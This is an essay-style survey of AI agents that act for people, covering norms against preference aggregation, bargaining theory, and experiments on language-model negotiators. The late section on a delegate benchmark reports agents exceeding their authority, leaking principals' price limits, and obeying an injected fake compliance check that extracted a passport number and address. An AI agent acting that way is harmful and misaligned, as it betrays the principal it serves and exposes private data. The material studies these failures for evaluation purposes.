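Tan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected, rather than aim to satisfy people's combined preferences. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Tan and colleagues accept that a reward function can work for a narrow task such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade time against comfort. But they object to using one to measure what is good for a person, or for everyone.

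They point out that much of the training data isn't about personal preferences. Developers usually ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want it for themselves. The right way to combine the judgments depends on which question the annotators answered. For example, most users may say they would enjoy a model that can write out copyrighted stories. That is a fair measure of enjoyment but not of whether the model should do it, and it might be better to give the copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice a certain kind of abuse, a majority vote will label it harmless, so developers might give more weight to the people it targets.

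Norms would solve several of the problems in the thermostat example. Alice, Ben and Chloe could agree to keep the office between 21 and 23 degrees, let anyone use a heater or fan at their desk, and make exceptions for medical reasons. Rob would no longer have to compare Ben's discomfort with Alice's every morning, and Ben would gain little by saying he wants 28. In the Pell Grant example, the company could require its chatbot to tell students about any aid they might qualify for. This would protect low-income students even though most customers would rather read something else.

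But the three colleagues still have to choose the norms. Ben now has a reason to exaggerate during the negotiation, and Gibbard's theorem applies to a choice among three or more rules as it does to a choice among temperatures. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about "constitutions", the written principles that some developers use to train models. Constitutions also combine different people's preferences, and someone has to decide what to do when two principles conflict. Negotiating a norm still has some advantages over averaging reports every day, because people have to defend their positions to each other and may not know which side of the rule they will be on later.

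Tan and colleagues suggest that when people can't agree, the system could follow the norms they *would* agree to if they negotiated. Rob would then have to predict the outcome of a negotiation that never took place, so he would again be inferring preferences, with little evidence to check his answer against. They also suggest that people use separate AI systems when their choices hardly affect anyone else, which works for chatbots but not for shared thermostats. They acknowledge that disagreement is dangerous when the effects on others are serious, and hope that people can at least agree on minimum safety standards. They argue that this should be easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences, which seems right.

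The proposal is least developed on who takes part. Tan and colleagues call for democratic bodies with real authority over AI systems, and say we should make sure "that a 'we' exists" to endorse the standards. They also warn that companies answer to investors and markets. A company that writes the norms for its own assistant has an interest in what counts as good assistance, and most people who use the assistant will have had no say. In the office, the three colleagues might agree to turn the heating off at 7 p.m., which would suit them but not the cleaner who arrives at 8.

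## Dealing with other agents whose preferences are hidden

Rob was supposed to serve everyone who shared the thermostat, but when he negotiates with a hotel's software, he serves only Alice. Each side may gain by hiding which prices it would accept. Hidden preferences can do harm even without such a conflict, because two agents that would both gain by cooperating may not trust each other enough to try.

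### How doubt alone can destroy cooperation

Suppose Rob and another traveller's assistant could save money by pooling what they know about hotel prices. Each decides whether to cooperate or hold back without seeing the other's decision. Their payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Hold back | 2 | 1 |

Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Both agents do best if both cooperate, but an agent that cooperates alone gets the worst result. If Rob thinks the other assistant will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p to him and holding back is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. He should therefore cooperate only if p is above one half. If each assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the other always holds back, neither will cooperate, even if both are wrong.

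A much smaller doubt can have the same effect, because each agent also has to consider the other's doubts. Suppose holding back gives each agent a private bonus t on top of the payoffs in the table. The bonus is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.1, and each agent knows only its own. Every type still prefers mutual cooperation, worth 3, to mutual holding back, worth at most 2.1. But an agent now cooperates only if t is below 2p − 1, and cooperation unravels:

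1. An agent with a bonus above 1 holds back whatever the other does, so p can't be more than 1/1.1, or 91%.
2. Agents with a bonus above 2 × 0.91 − 1 = 0.82 therefore hold back too, so p can't be more than 74%.
3. Agents with a bonus above 0.49 then hold back, so p can't be more than 44%.
4. This is below one half, so nobody cooperates.

No type cooperates, even though only 9% of types have a reason to hold back whatever the other agent does. If the largest possible bonus were 1 instead of 1.1, everyone could cooperate.

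This is an example of a *Bayesian game*, the kind that Harsanyi introduced, with private types drawn from known probabilities. A strategy gives an action for every type a player might have. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each type of each player i chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(t<sub>j</sub> | t<sub>i</sub>) · u<sub>i</sub>(a, s<sub>j</sub>(t<sub>j</sub>); t<sub>i</sub>)

where the sum runs over the other player's possible types t<sub>j</sub>, and s<sub>j</sub> is the other player's strategy. The other assistant responds to everything Rob might be, so Rob's result depends partly on what he would have done with a bonus he doesn't have. In the example with bonuses up to 1.1, the only equilibrium is for every type to hold back.

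### Inferring a counterpart's aims from its moves

Rob could try to learn a counterpart's preferences from its behavior, as he learned Alice's, but a counterpart such as a hotel may choose its actions to mislead him.

Suppose Alice values a room at €200, and the hotel's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be €120 or €170. Rob offers €140. If the hotel refuses, the talks have a 20% chance of ending. If they continue, Rob can raise his offer to €175 or repeat €140 as his final offer.

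If Rob assumes refusals are honest, he will conclude that the hotel needs €170 and raise his offer. A hotel that would accept €120 should then always refuse, because it expects 0.8 × 55 = €44 of profit by refusing and only €20 by accepting. But if Rob never raised his offer, such a hotel would never bluff, so every refusal would be honest and Rob should raise his offer.

In equilibrium, both sides are unpredictable. The low-price hotel refuses with probability 5/7, and Rob raises his offer after a refusal with probability 1/7. After a refusal, the probability that the hotel would accept €120 is

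(0.5 × 5/7) / (0.5 × 5/7 + 0.5) = 5/12

or about 42%, compared with 50% before. Rob then expects to gain €25 for Alice whether he raises his offer or repeats it, and the low-price hotel expects €20 whether it accepts or bluffs. A refusal that would have settled the question if the hotel were honest has told Rob very little.

This is a harder version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating what someone wants from how they choose. How the hotel chooses now depends on what it believes about Rob, including how it expects him to interpret a refusal. The Boltzmann rule doesn't help because it models random errors, and a bluff is a deliberate response to the observer.

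Rob learns more from moves that would lose a bluffing hotel money on average. If refusing ended the talks more than 64% of the time, a hotel with a low minimum price would do better to accept €140, even if Rob raised his offer whenever the talks continued. A refusal would then be good evidence of a high minimum price. Rob could also look at prices the hotel accepted from other guests, although a hotel that expects this has a reason to bluff with them too.

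### Bargaining with private values

In the hotel example, only one side had private information. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a sale in which both sides do. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed offer. In the standard example, the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

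Honest offers would lead to every worthwhile trade, but each side gains by shading its offer. Suppose the seller honestly asks for c and the buyer's value is 0.6. If the buyer bids 0.6, she expects a profit of 0.09. If she bids 0.4, she misses some trades but pays less in the others, and expects a profit of 0.12.

When both sides shade, there is an equilibrium in which

- the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12
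- the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4

To see why the buyer's bid is optimal, suppose the seller's asking prices are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, as they are here. If the buyer raises her bid b slightly, she makes a few more trades, each worth v − b to her. But she also pays more in all the trades she would have made anyway. The price in those trades rises by half as much as her bid, and their number is proportional to b − 1/4. The gain and the loss are equal when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives the formula above. The same reasoning gives the seller's optimal asking price.

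The bid reaches the asking price only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. If the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4, the buyer bids 0.48, the seller asks for 0.52, and they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.5.

We can work out the loss from the gap d = v − c, which has density 1 − d for values between 0 and 1. The possible gains average ∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6. In equilibrium, trade happens only when d is at least 1/4, so the gains average 9/64, which is 27/32, or about 84%, of what is possible. About 44% of worthwhile trades don't happen, but they are the ones with the least to gain.

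People seem to behave in much the same way. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two experiments in which each person bargained for 50 rounds under this rule. Individual offers agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverer procedure might seem able to recover the missing 16%. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can do so without outside money. Their theorem applies to one buyer and one seller of a single item under these conditions:

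- The two values are private and independent, each with a positive density over a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Each side cares only about the item's value to it and the money it pays or receives, and these simply add up.
- Each side does best by following the procedure, given that the other does.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
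- Nobody else puts in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

Under one simple payment rule, the buyer reports a value v, the seller reports a cost c, and they trade if v is at least c. The buyer then pays c and the seller receives v. Neither side has a reason to lie, because neither report affects the reporter's own price. But the buyer and seller each gain v − c, while the trade creates only v − c in total, so someone else has to contribute the other v − c. In the uniform example, this subsidy averages 1/6, as much as the average total gain from trade.

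*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition that any unsubsidised procedure must meet. In the uniform example, the average of 2(v − c) − 1 over all pairs of values, counting pairs that don't trade as 0, must not be negative. If the two sides trade whenever v exceeds c, the average is −1/6, the same shortfall as above. If they trade only when the gap is at least 1/4, as in the sealed-offer equilibrium, the average is zero. That equilibrium therefore does as well as any unsubsidised procedure can in this example.

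Liu and colleagues prove that the best procedure keeps at least half of the possible gains for every distribution, and no more than half for some. They also call such procedures complex and brittle, because the procedures depend on the exact probabilities of the values.

The theorem doesn't apply if both sides know that trade is worthwhile. For example, if the buyer's value is always above 0.6 and the seller's cost is always below 0.4, they can trade at 0.5. Garratt and Pycia (2015) show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade can also be possible when a person's utility isn't just the value of the item plus the value of their money, as long as their utility function doesn't respond too strongly to their private information. Where the theorem does apply, better negotiating can't remove the loss, because the loss comes from each side's incentive to misrepresent its value.

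### When separately built agents clash

So far, both agents have known the probabilities and played the same equilibrium. Agents from different developers may do neither.

The sealed-offer game has many equilibria. In one, everyone expects to trade at 0.4. Buyers whose value is at least 0.4 bid 0.4 and the others bid 0, while sellers whose cost is at most 0.4 ask for 0.4 and the others ask for 1. Nobody can do better by acting differently. The same is true if everyone expects to trade at 0.6, and either convention achieves 72% of the possible gains.

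Suppose one company has trained its buying agent among agents that trade at 0.4, and another has trained its selling agent among agents that trade at 0.6. The buyer never bids more than 0.4 and the seller never asks for less than 0.6, so they never trade, even when the item is worth 1 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. Neither developer could have detected this problem, called *equilibrium selection*, by testing its agent with copies of itself.

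Agents can also start with different beliefs about each other. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium normally requires a common prior, but two developers may reasonably choose different priors when they have little evidence about each other's agents. This *prior selection* problem is most dangerous when agents can make threats.

Suppose another agent demands a payment that would cost Alice 4 units and threatens to do her 10 units of damage if Rob refuses. It may have committed itself to carrying out the threat, which would also hurt it, or it may be bluffing. Rob should pay if he thinks the chance that the threat is real is above 40%. The other agent will commit itself only if it expects him to pay. If it thinks Rob puts the chance at 60% when he actually puts it at 20%, it will commit itself and he will refuse. It will then carry out the threat, and both sides will lose even though each acted sensibly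 on its own beliefs.

This couldn't happen if they shared a prior and knew it. If both assigned 20%, the other agent would expect Rob to refuse and so would not bind itself. If both assigned 60%, Rob would pay. A shared prior therefore prevents the damage, but it may do so by making extortion succeed. The agents can't arrive at a shared prior by averaging the beliefs they report, because Rob would gain by claiming to think the threat was a bluff. Their developers could instead agree in advance on a method for calculating such probabilities from evidence that both agents can see.

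Developers could agree on how to handle a few high-stakes situations without agreeing on everything else, and they may want separate agents for other reasons. So even developers who could agree on all this might not build a single agent for everyone, though doing so would avoid the problem.

### How language models bargain

Language models don't calculate these equilibria before they negotiate, so researchers have tested what they do instead. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models negotiate over 600 products. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each side had a secret limit on the price it could accept, and for 200 of the products no price suited both sides.

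When a deal was possible, the models usually reached one, with average deal rates from 86.4% to 98.0% depending on the model and its role. OpenAI's o3 did best, taking 77.0% of the surplus as a seller and 47.2% as a buyer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then made large concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and an agent that concedes quickly reveals how much more it would pay. Gemini took only 24.3% of the surplus in that role and also reached the fewest deals.

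When no deal could suit both sides, pressure from o3 as the buyer led some sellers to accept a loss. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, but o3 never did when it negotiated with itself. The high deal rates don't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which limits what agents can achieve when each pursues its own interest perfectly. An agent that reveals too much may complete more trades at its principal's expense. The products also often left a wide range of prices acceptable to both sides.

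*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares models with a theoretical benchmark. A buyer and a seller negotiate the quantity of a product and the total payment, exchanging offers and messages for up to ten rounds. Each side's profit loses value with every round. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller thinks the two equally likely. The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which players make the best choice at every stage given their beliefs, and update those beliefs by Bayes' rule after each move. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because a deal is always worthwhile and only one side has private information. The benchmark reaches almost all of the possible surplus.

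Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model negotiated with itself:

| | Agreement | Average rounds | Share of surplus, ignoring delay | Share of surplus, counting delay | Deals in which a side lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
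| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | – |

The models found good deals slowly. Delay alone lost 21% to 34% of the possible surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, since a round between language models takes seconds and may cost a real company very little. The loss-making deals are more worrying, because the models had instructions to reject them. Almost all came from the two models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B.

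The models handled private information only partly as the theory predicts. In theory, a seller making the first offer should propose terms that high-demand and low-demand buyers will respond to differently. As sellers, the models instead proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two levels of demand. Buyers who went first mostly revealed their demand, asking for 77.8 units when it was high and 41.6 when it was low.

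Some buyers did bluff. Another model classified the buyers' reasoning and judged that high-demand buyers tried to look like low-demand buyers in 13.8% of their turns on average, while low-demand buyers tried to look like high-demand ones in 1.3%. But the high-demand buyers bluffed least when they were impatient, the opposite of what the equilibrium predicts. A counterpart that assumed equilibrium play would therefore make mistakes about their demand.

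Liang and Xu also had the three companies' flagship models negotiate with each other, which gives some evidence on equilibrium selection. All 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement, so the models' different habits didn't cause the breakdowns that can happen with sealed offers, but they did affect who gained. When Gemini 3 Pro negotiated with itself, the buyer got 54% of the surplus. Gemini got 79% when it bought from Qwen3-Max, and Qwen3-Max got 61% when it bought from Gemini. Tests of a model against itself therefore didn't predict how it would do against others. These agents had ten rounds to adjust to each other, got nothing if they failed to agree, and had no way to make threats, so their consistent agreement is only mildly reassuring about more dangerous encounters.

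### Disclosure and commitment

Agents could avoid much of this trouble if they could show each other what they want. Words alone are weak evidence, because a hotel that would accept €120 can claim to need €170. In Liang and Xu's experiments, removing messages and leaving only numerical offers reduced agreement from 98.9% to 96.4%.

If buyers could prove their values instead of only stating them, those with the lowest values would do so to get a lower price. Sellers would then assume that the remaining buyers had higher values, which would give those with the next-lowest values a reason to prove theirs, and so on until nearly everyone had disclosed. But a seller who knows the buyer's value and can set the price will charge exactly that much. Trade would be efficient but the buyer would gain nothing, so she would want to agree on how to set the price before she revealed anything.

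An AI agent could let its counterpart inspect its instructions, a kind of proof that people can't offer. However, its principal chooses those instructions and may choose them to mislead, so the counterpart could confirm that they are real and still be wrong about what the principal wants. Liang and Xu told both agents each side's discount factor, a measure of patience, then varied the stated factor for one side without changing that side's real loss from delay. When a buyer's real factor was 0.9 per round, five of the nine models earned more on average if the instructions gave a lower one. When a seller's was 0.7, seven of the nine earned more if the instructions said 0.9.

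Disclosure doesn't determine which equilibrium agents reach either. If both assistants in the assurance game prove that their bonuses are below 1, they can both cooperate, but it is still an equilibrium for both to hold back.

A commitment can solve both problems in that game. Suppose Rob can visibly and irrevocably cooperate first. The other assistant will then cooperate if its bonus is below 1, which has a probability of 91%, so cooperating first is worth 3 × 0.91 = 2.73 to Rob. If he visibly holds back, the other assistant will too, and he gets at most 2.1. The first mover should therefore cooperate whatever its bonus, although neither assistant would cooperate if they moved at the same time.

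Dafoe and colleagues give the everyday example of a car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver will make room only if the car will keep moving and not stay in her lane. Both gain if the car can credibly promise this. But Dafoe and colleagues warn that some abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to abilities that help them coerce. The threatening agent also used a commitment. A designer might let agents bind themselves only to promises, but the difference between a promise and a threat isn't always clear. "I will leave unless you lower the price" is both an ordinary bargaining position and a threat.

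### Mediators and agreed rules

Two agents could instead report their values privately to a mediator, which would decide whether they trade and at what price. This can prevent clashes between conventions, because the mediator chooses which convention to use. But the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to mediators, so an honest mediator without a subsidy can't arrange every worthwhile trade.

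The mediator may also have its own interests. For example, a company that runs a marketplace for AI agents could try to maximise its own profit. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2026) points out that Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a profit-maximising broker, but that researchers largely neglected this case until recently. In the uniform example, such a broker would arrange a trade only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 1/2. These trades would achieve half of the possible gains, and the broker would keep half of that.

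Another option is for the seller to name a price that the buyer can only accept or refuse. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) describes how this loses some gains, because the seller asks for more than its cost and some buyers who value the item above that cost refuse. Finally, the agents could agree beforehand on a fixed price and trade only if both want to. For the uniform example, the options compare as follows:

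| Procedure | They trade when | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports with a subsidy | v ≥ c | 100%, before subtracting a subsidy of the same size |
| Sealed offers, linear equilibrium | v − c ≥ 1/4 | 84% |
| Seller names a price | v ≥ (1 + c)/2 | 75% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | v ≥ 1/2 ≥ c | 75% |
| Profit-maximising broker | v − c ≥ 1/2 | 50% |

The fixed price achieves 9 percentage points less of the possible gains than sealed offers, but neither agent needs any beliefs about the other. Each accepts if the price is good for it, so different priors can't cause a clash and bluffing gains nothing. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that fixed prices, possibly chosen at random, are the only unsubsidised procedures that make honesty best whatever the other side does and never leave anyone worse off. For agents that don't know who built their counterpart, this robustness may well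 be worth the loss. Someone still has to choose a sensible price, since 0.9 would achieve only 27% of the gains.

Good rules also don't guarantee that language models will use them well. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two Llama models, with 30 trials per condition. In one task, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second valued them the other way around. Giving each agent all of its preferred good is worth 400 in total, while splitting both goods equally is worth 300, or 75% of that.

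| | Llama 3.1 8B: agreement | Average efficiency of agreements | Llama 4 Scout: agreement | Average efficiency of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 90.0% | 75.3% | 93.3% | 76.1% |
| Fixed format for offers | 100% | 75.8% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Fixed format, with software checking each message | 100% | 78.2% | 100% | 82.8% |

With the fixed format, the agents agreed every time, though they had almost always agreed in free conversation too. At least two of the smaller model's three apparent failures there were agreements that the scoring software had missed. The format did less to help the agents discover that they wanted different things. In free conversation, both models did about as well as an equal split of everything would have, and even with the format they missed a sixth or more of the possible value.

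Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is always best under this rule. The item was worth 90 to one bidder, and 65 and 40 to the others. The bidder who valued it at 90 won every time with both models. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 for that bidder in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with winning bids between 75 and 100. These errors did no harm only because the next-highest bid was much lower. A bid of 75 would have lost to a rival bidding 80, and a bid of 100 would have beaten a rival bidding 95 but paid 5 more than the item was worth.

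## Trading on a person's behalf with other people's agents

When Rob bargained for a hotel room, he knew the room was worth €200 to Alice, but an agent usually has only an estimate of what its principal wants, and the other side hides what it would accept. Suppose Rob believes the room is worth €200 to Alice when it is worth €150, and he talks the hotel down to €170. He thinks he has gained her €30, but she has lost €20. The hotel has no reason to point this out, and a count of completed deals would include it as a success.

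In two Anthropic experiments, agents traded real goods with each other on behalf of real people. Both experiments used the company's own Claude models and its own staff. The participants probably understood the agents better than most customers would, and colleagues have less reason than strangers to take advantage of each other, so agents may do worse outside the company.

### A market of agents

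Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, each employee talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they would sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. Each then got an agent with instructions based on the interview and a budget of $100. The agents posted advertisements, haggled and closed deals in the company's messaging system. They could not consult their owners, an arrangement that Anthropic does not recommend outside the experiment.

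Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest, instead. The deals in one all-Opus market were real, and people met afterwards to hand over what their agents had sold. That market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Counting both purchases and sales, the average person took part in between five and six deals.

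Because chance decided who got which model, Anthropic could estimate what the better model was worth to its owner:

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.1 more |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
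| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher (not statistically significant) |

The average price was about $20, so the better model moved prices by 12% or 13% in its owner's favour. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic warns that the estimates of Opus's effect on prices could be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

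The price differences are transfers from one owner to another. If everyone upgraded from Haiku to Opus, sellers would gain about as much from their own better agents as they lost to the buyers' better agents. Nobody would gain much from the change in prices, yet each person would have a reason to pay for the upgrade. The extra deals could be a real benefit, since both sides usually gain from a willing trade, provided their agents have understood them.

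### Why people did not notice

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets and ranked them without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily happen by chance. Participants also rated the fairness of deals on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06.

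With only 28 people, the test could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. But people could easily overlook a loss of this kind. The bundles contained different goods, and someone who likes her new lamp may not care that another agent would have paid $2 less for it. In an ordinary market she would not even see the other agent's result. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor test of how well an agent bargains, and a company that trained its agents on satisfaction might never correct weak bargaining.

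### Tone, prices and a second snowboard

Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to start with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer significant.

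This is weaker evidence than the comparison between models, because people chose their own instructions. Those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed in other ways from those who wanted a friendly one. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's instructions do affect how their agents perform. Still, it seems that a seller who wants more money should think more about her asking price than about whether her agent is friendly or aggressive.

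One agent made a mistake unrelated to bargaining when it bought a man exactly the snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modelled his taste so accurately from so little information. But the agent didn't know that he already had the board, and so had little use for a second one. If the first board was worth $200 to him and a spare was worth $10, an agent that estimated his taste perfectly could still waste most of what he paid. He would have spotted the problem at once if the agent had shown him the purchase before agreeing to it.

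### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled experiment. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then traded with other people's agents to find them a book for the summer. Participants also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic compare each agent's estimate of its owner's preferences with the owner's own ranking.

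On average, the agents' rankings of ten books matched their owners' on 61% of pairs. Random guessing would match on 50%, so 61% is about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But an agent might do better than 50% without any conversation by assuming that its owner likes what most people like, in which case the conversation contributed less than 11 percentage points.

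Suppose two agents swap books whenever each thinks its owner would prefer the other's book, and each is right 61% of the time, independently of the other. The results are:

| Result of the swap | Agents right 61% of the time | Agents right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both owners prefer their new book | 37% | 81% |
| One gains and the other loses | 48% | 18% |
| Both would rather have their old book back | 15% | 1% |

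Each of these agents got the book it was trying to get, so better bargaining could not have helped. The table probably makes the errors look worse than they are, since agents are more likely to misrank books that their owner likes almost equally.

Choosing from a longer list doesn't solve the problem. If the owner's liking for each book and the agent's estimate of it follow normal distributions, agreement on 61% of pairs implies a correlation of about 0.34. If the agent could then take its top-ranked book of the ten, the owner's average gain over a random book would be only 34% of what her real favourite would give her.

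This fits what Anthropic found on the trading floors, where the agents traded well and the markets fell short mostly because the agents did not know enough about their owners. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the first experiment, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This time the researchers chose the instructions, so the result does not depend on what kind of person asks for an aggressive agent.

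If missing information is the main problem, Alice might gain more from another five minutes of conversation than from a better negotiator. But a better model may also learn more from the same five minutes, so the effects of better information and better negotiation are hard to separate in practice.

### Keeping within limits and keeping secrets

In the Anthropic markets, nobody gained by tricking an agent. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested agents against a counterpart that exploits their mistakes. The standards in its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, come from the legal duties of a human agent. An agent should not accept terms worse than its principal's limit, exceed its authority, or reveal its principal's secrets. It should also be honest and persistent, but the main score covers only the first three duties and whether the agent reached the right outcome.

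The tasks include refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The principal sets two thresholds: the agent may accept any offer above the higher one, must refuse any offer below the lower one, and must ask her about offers in between. In 28% of situations, there are also documents that the agent may share only with the principal's permission. In 30%, she raises her minimum partway through. A simple program plays the principal, so the agent always gets a clear answer when it asks.

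A program also plays the counterpart. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and won't move. Liu measures the agent's success at bargaining as

(v − r) / (v* − r)

where v is the value of the deal, r is the principal's limit and v* is the best value that an agent could get without breaking its duties. If Alice would accept €200 for her bicycle and the best possible price is €300, selling it for €230 scores 0.3.

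A careful agent that followed fixed rules scored 0.70 on average, but its score fell to zero when Liu added a sentence to its messages that revealed the limit. That result follows directly from how the counterpart works, and Liu acknowledges that today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. But the same thing happened to language-model agents in natural conversation. In one dispute, an internet company offered a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that the customer would file a complaint unless the credit was at least $145, and the company settled at $145.

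Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,435 scenarios. These are the results for the rule-based agent and four of the models:

| Agent | Right outcome with no breach | Reached a deal | Revealed the limit | Acted without required approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful fixed rules | 92% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 82% | 2% | 10% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 70% | 48% | 2% |
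| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 18% | 13% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | 80% | 20% |

The best model reached as many deals as the careful program but broke more rules and got worse terms. Across all 17 models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach. Almost every model revealed its principal's limit more often than it accepted a deal below that limit. After the principal raised her minimum, 15% of the agreements the models reached fell below the new figure.

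Hiding an instruction in the counterpart's message was the most effective trick on average. One message contained a fake compliance check that required AI agents to confirm the customer's passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both. Models obeyed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that included them. The agents that obeyed treated the counterpart's words as orders from their principal instead of as evidence about the counterpart, which is how Rob was supposed to treat the hotel's words.

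Attempts to fix these problems in one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had limited success. Giving it a checklist of its duties did not significantly change the main score. Software that blocked unapproved commitments stopped nearly all the unauthorised deals, but it did not read the agent's messages, so it could not stop the agent from revealing secrets. Prompts from another benchmark reduced breaches, but also cut the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 59% to 26%.

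The models ran with little or no reasoning before each reply, and the tests did not include leading commercial models such as Claude or GPT. The best current agents may therefore do better than these percentages suggest. For any agent, though, reaching a deal is different from representing someone properly.

### Failing to carry out a joint plan

Agents can fail even when they know exactly what their principals want and have no reason to deceive each other. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of language models share resources such as wood and stone in games of four rounds. Each agent had private projects, such as one that turned three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. Each agent could send up to five messages before both decided at the same time what to buy. If together they tried to buy more than the pool contained, both got nothing.

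All three models could find the best joint plan when working alone with full information, so the puzzle was not too hard. In pairs, they often failed to carry out such a plan. A pair's results depended on how much the two agents' projects competed for resources. Yao and colleagues measured this by comparing the most the two agents could earn together with the sum of what each could earn with the whole pool to itself.

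| Best joint total, as a share of separate totals | Points earned without messages | Points earned with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| 80% | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| 100% | 56.8% | 87.2% |

The points are a share of the best joint total. Talking helped a lot, even when the two sets of projects were fully compatible, because there could be several good plans and the agents had to choose the same one. Agents that talked still fell short of the best total, and the shortfall grew as the projects conflicted more.

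The agents often stuck to an early proposal after a better one was available, or lost track of what they had agreed. They also fell back on equal splits, much as the Llama agents did when dividing two goods. Suppose a pool has six units of wood. Rob's project needs four and earns 50 points, while the other agent's needs two and earns 30. Giving Rob four units and the other agent two would earn 80 points in total. If they split the wood equally, Rob can't finish his project and they earn only 30.

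Remembering earlier rounds had mixed effects. When Yao and colleagues erased one agent's memory after each round, pairs of GPT-5 mini and pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash found the best plan 6.3 and 7.7 percentage points less often, respectively. But when the Qwen agents' projects were fully compatible, memory seemed to keep them on a mediocre plan. After rounds that could have gone better, pairs with intact memories repeated their previous purchases 61% of the time, compared with 21% for pairs in which one agent had forgotten them. These figures come from only 75 rounds.

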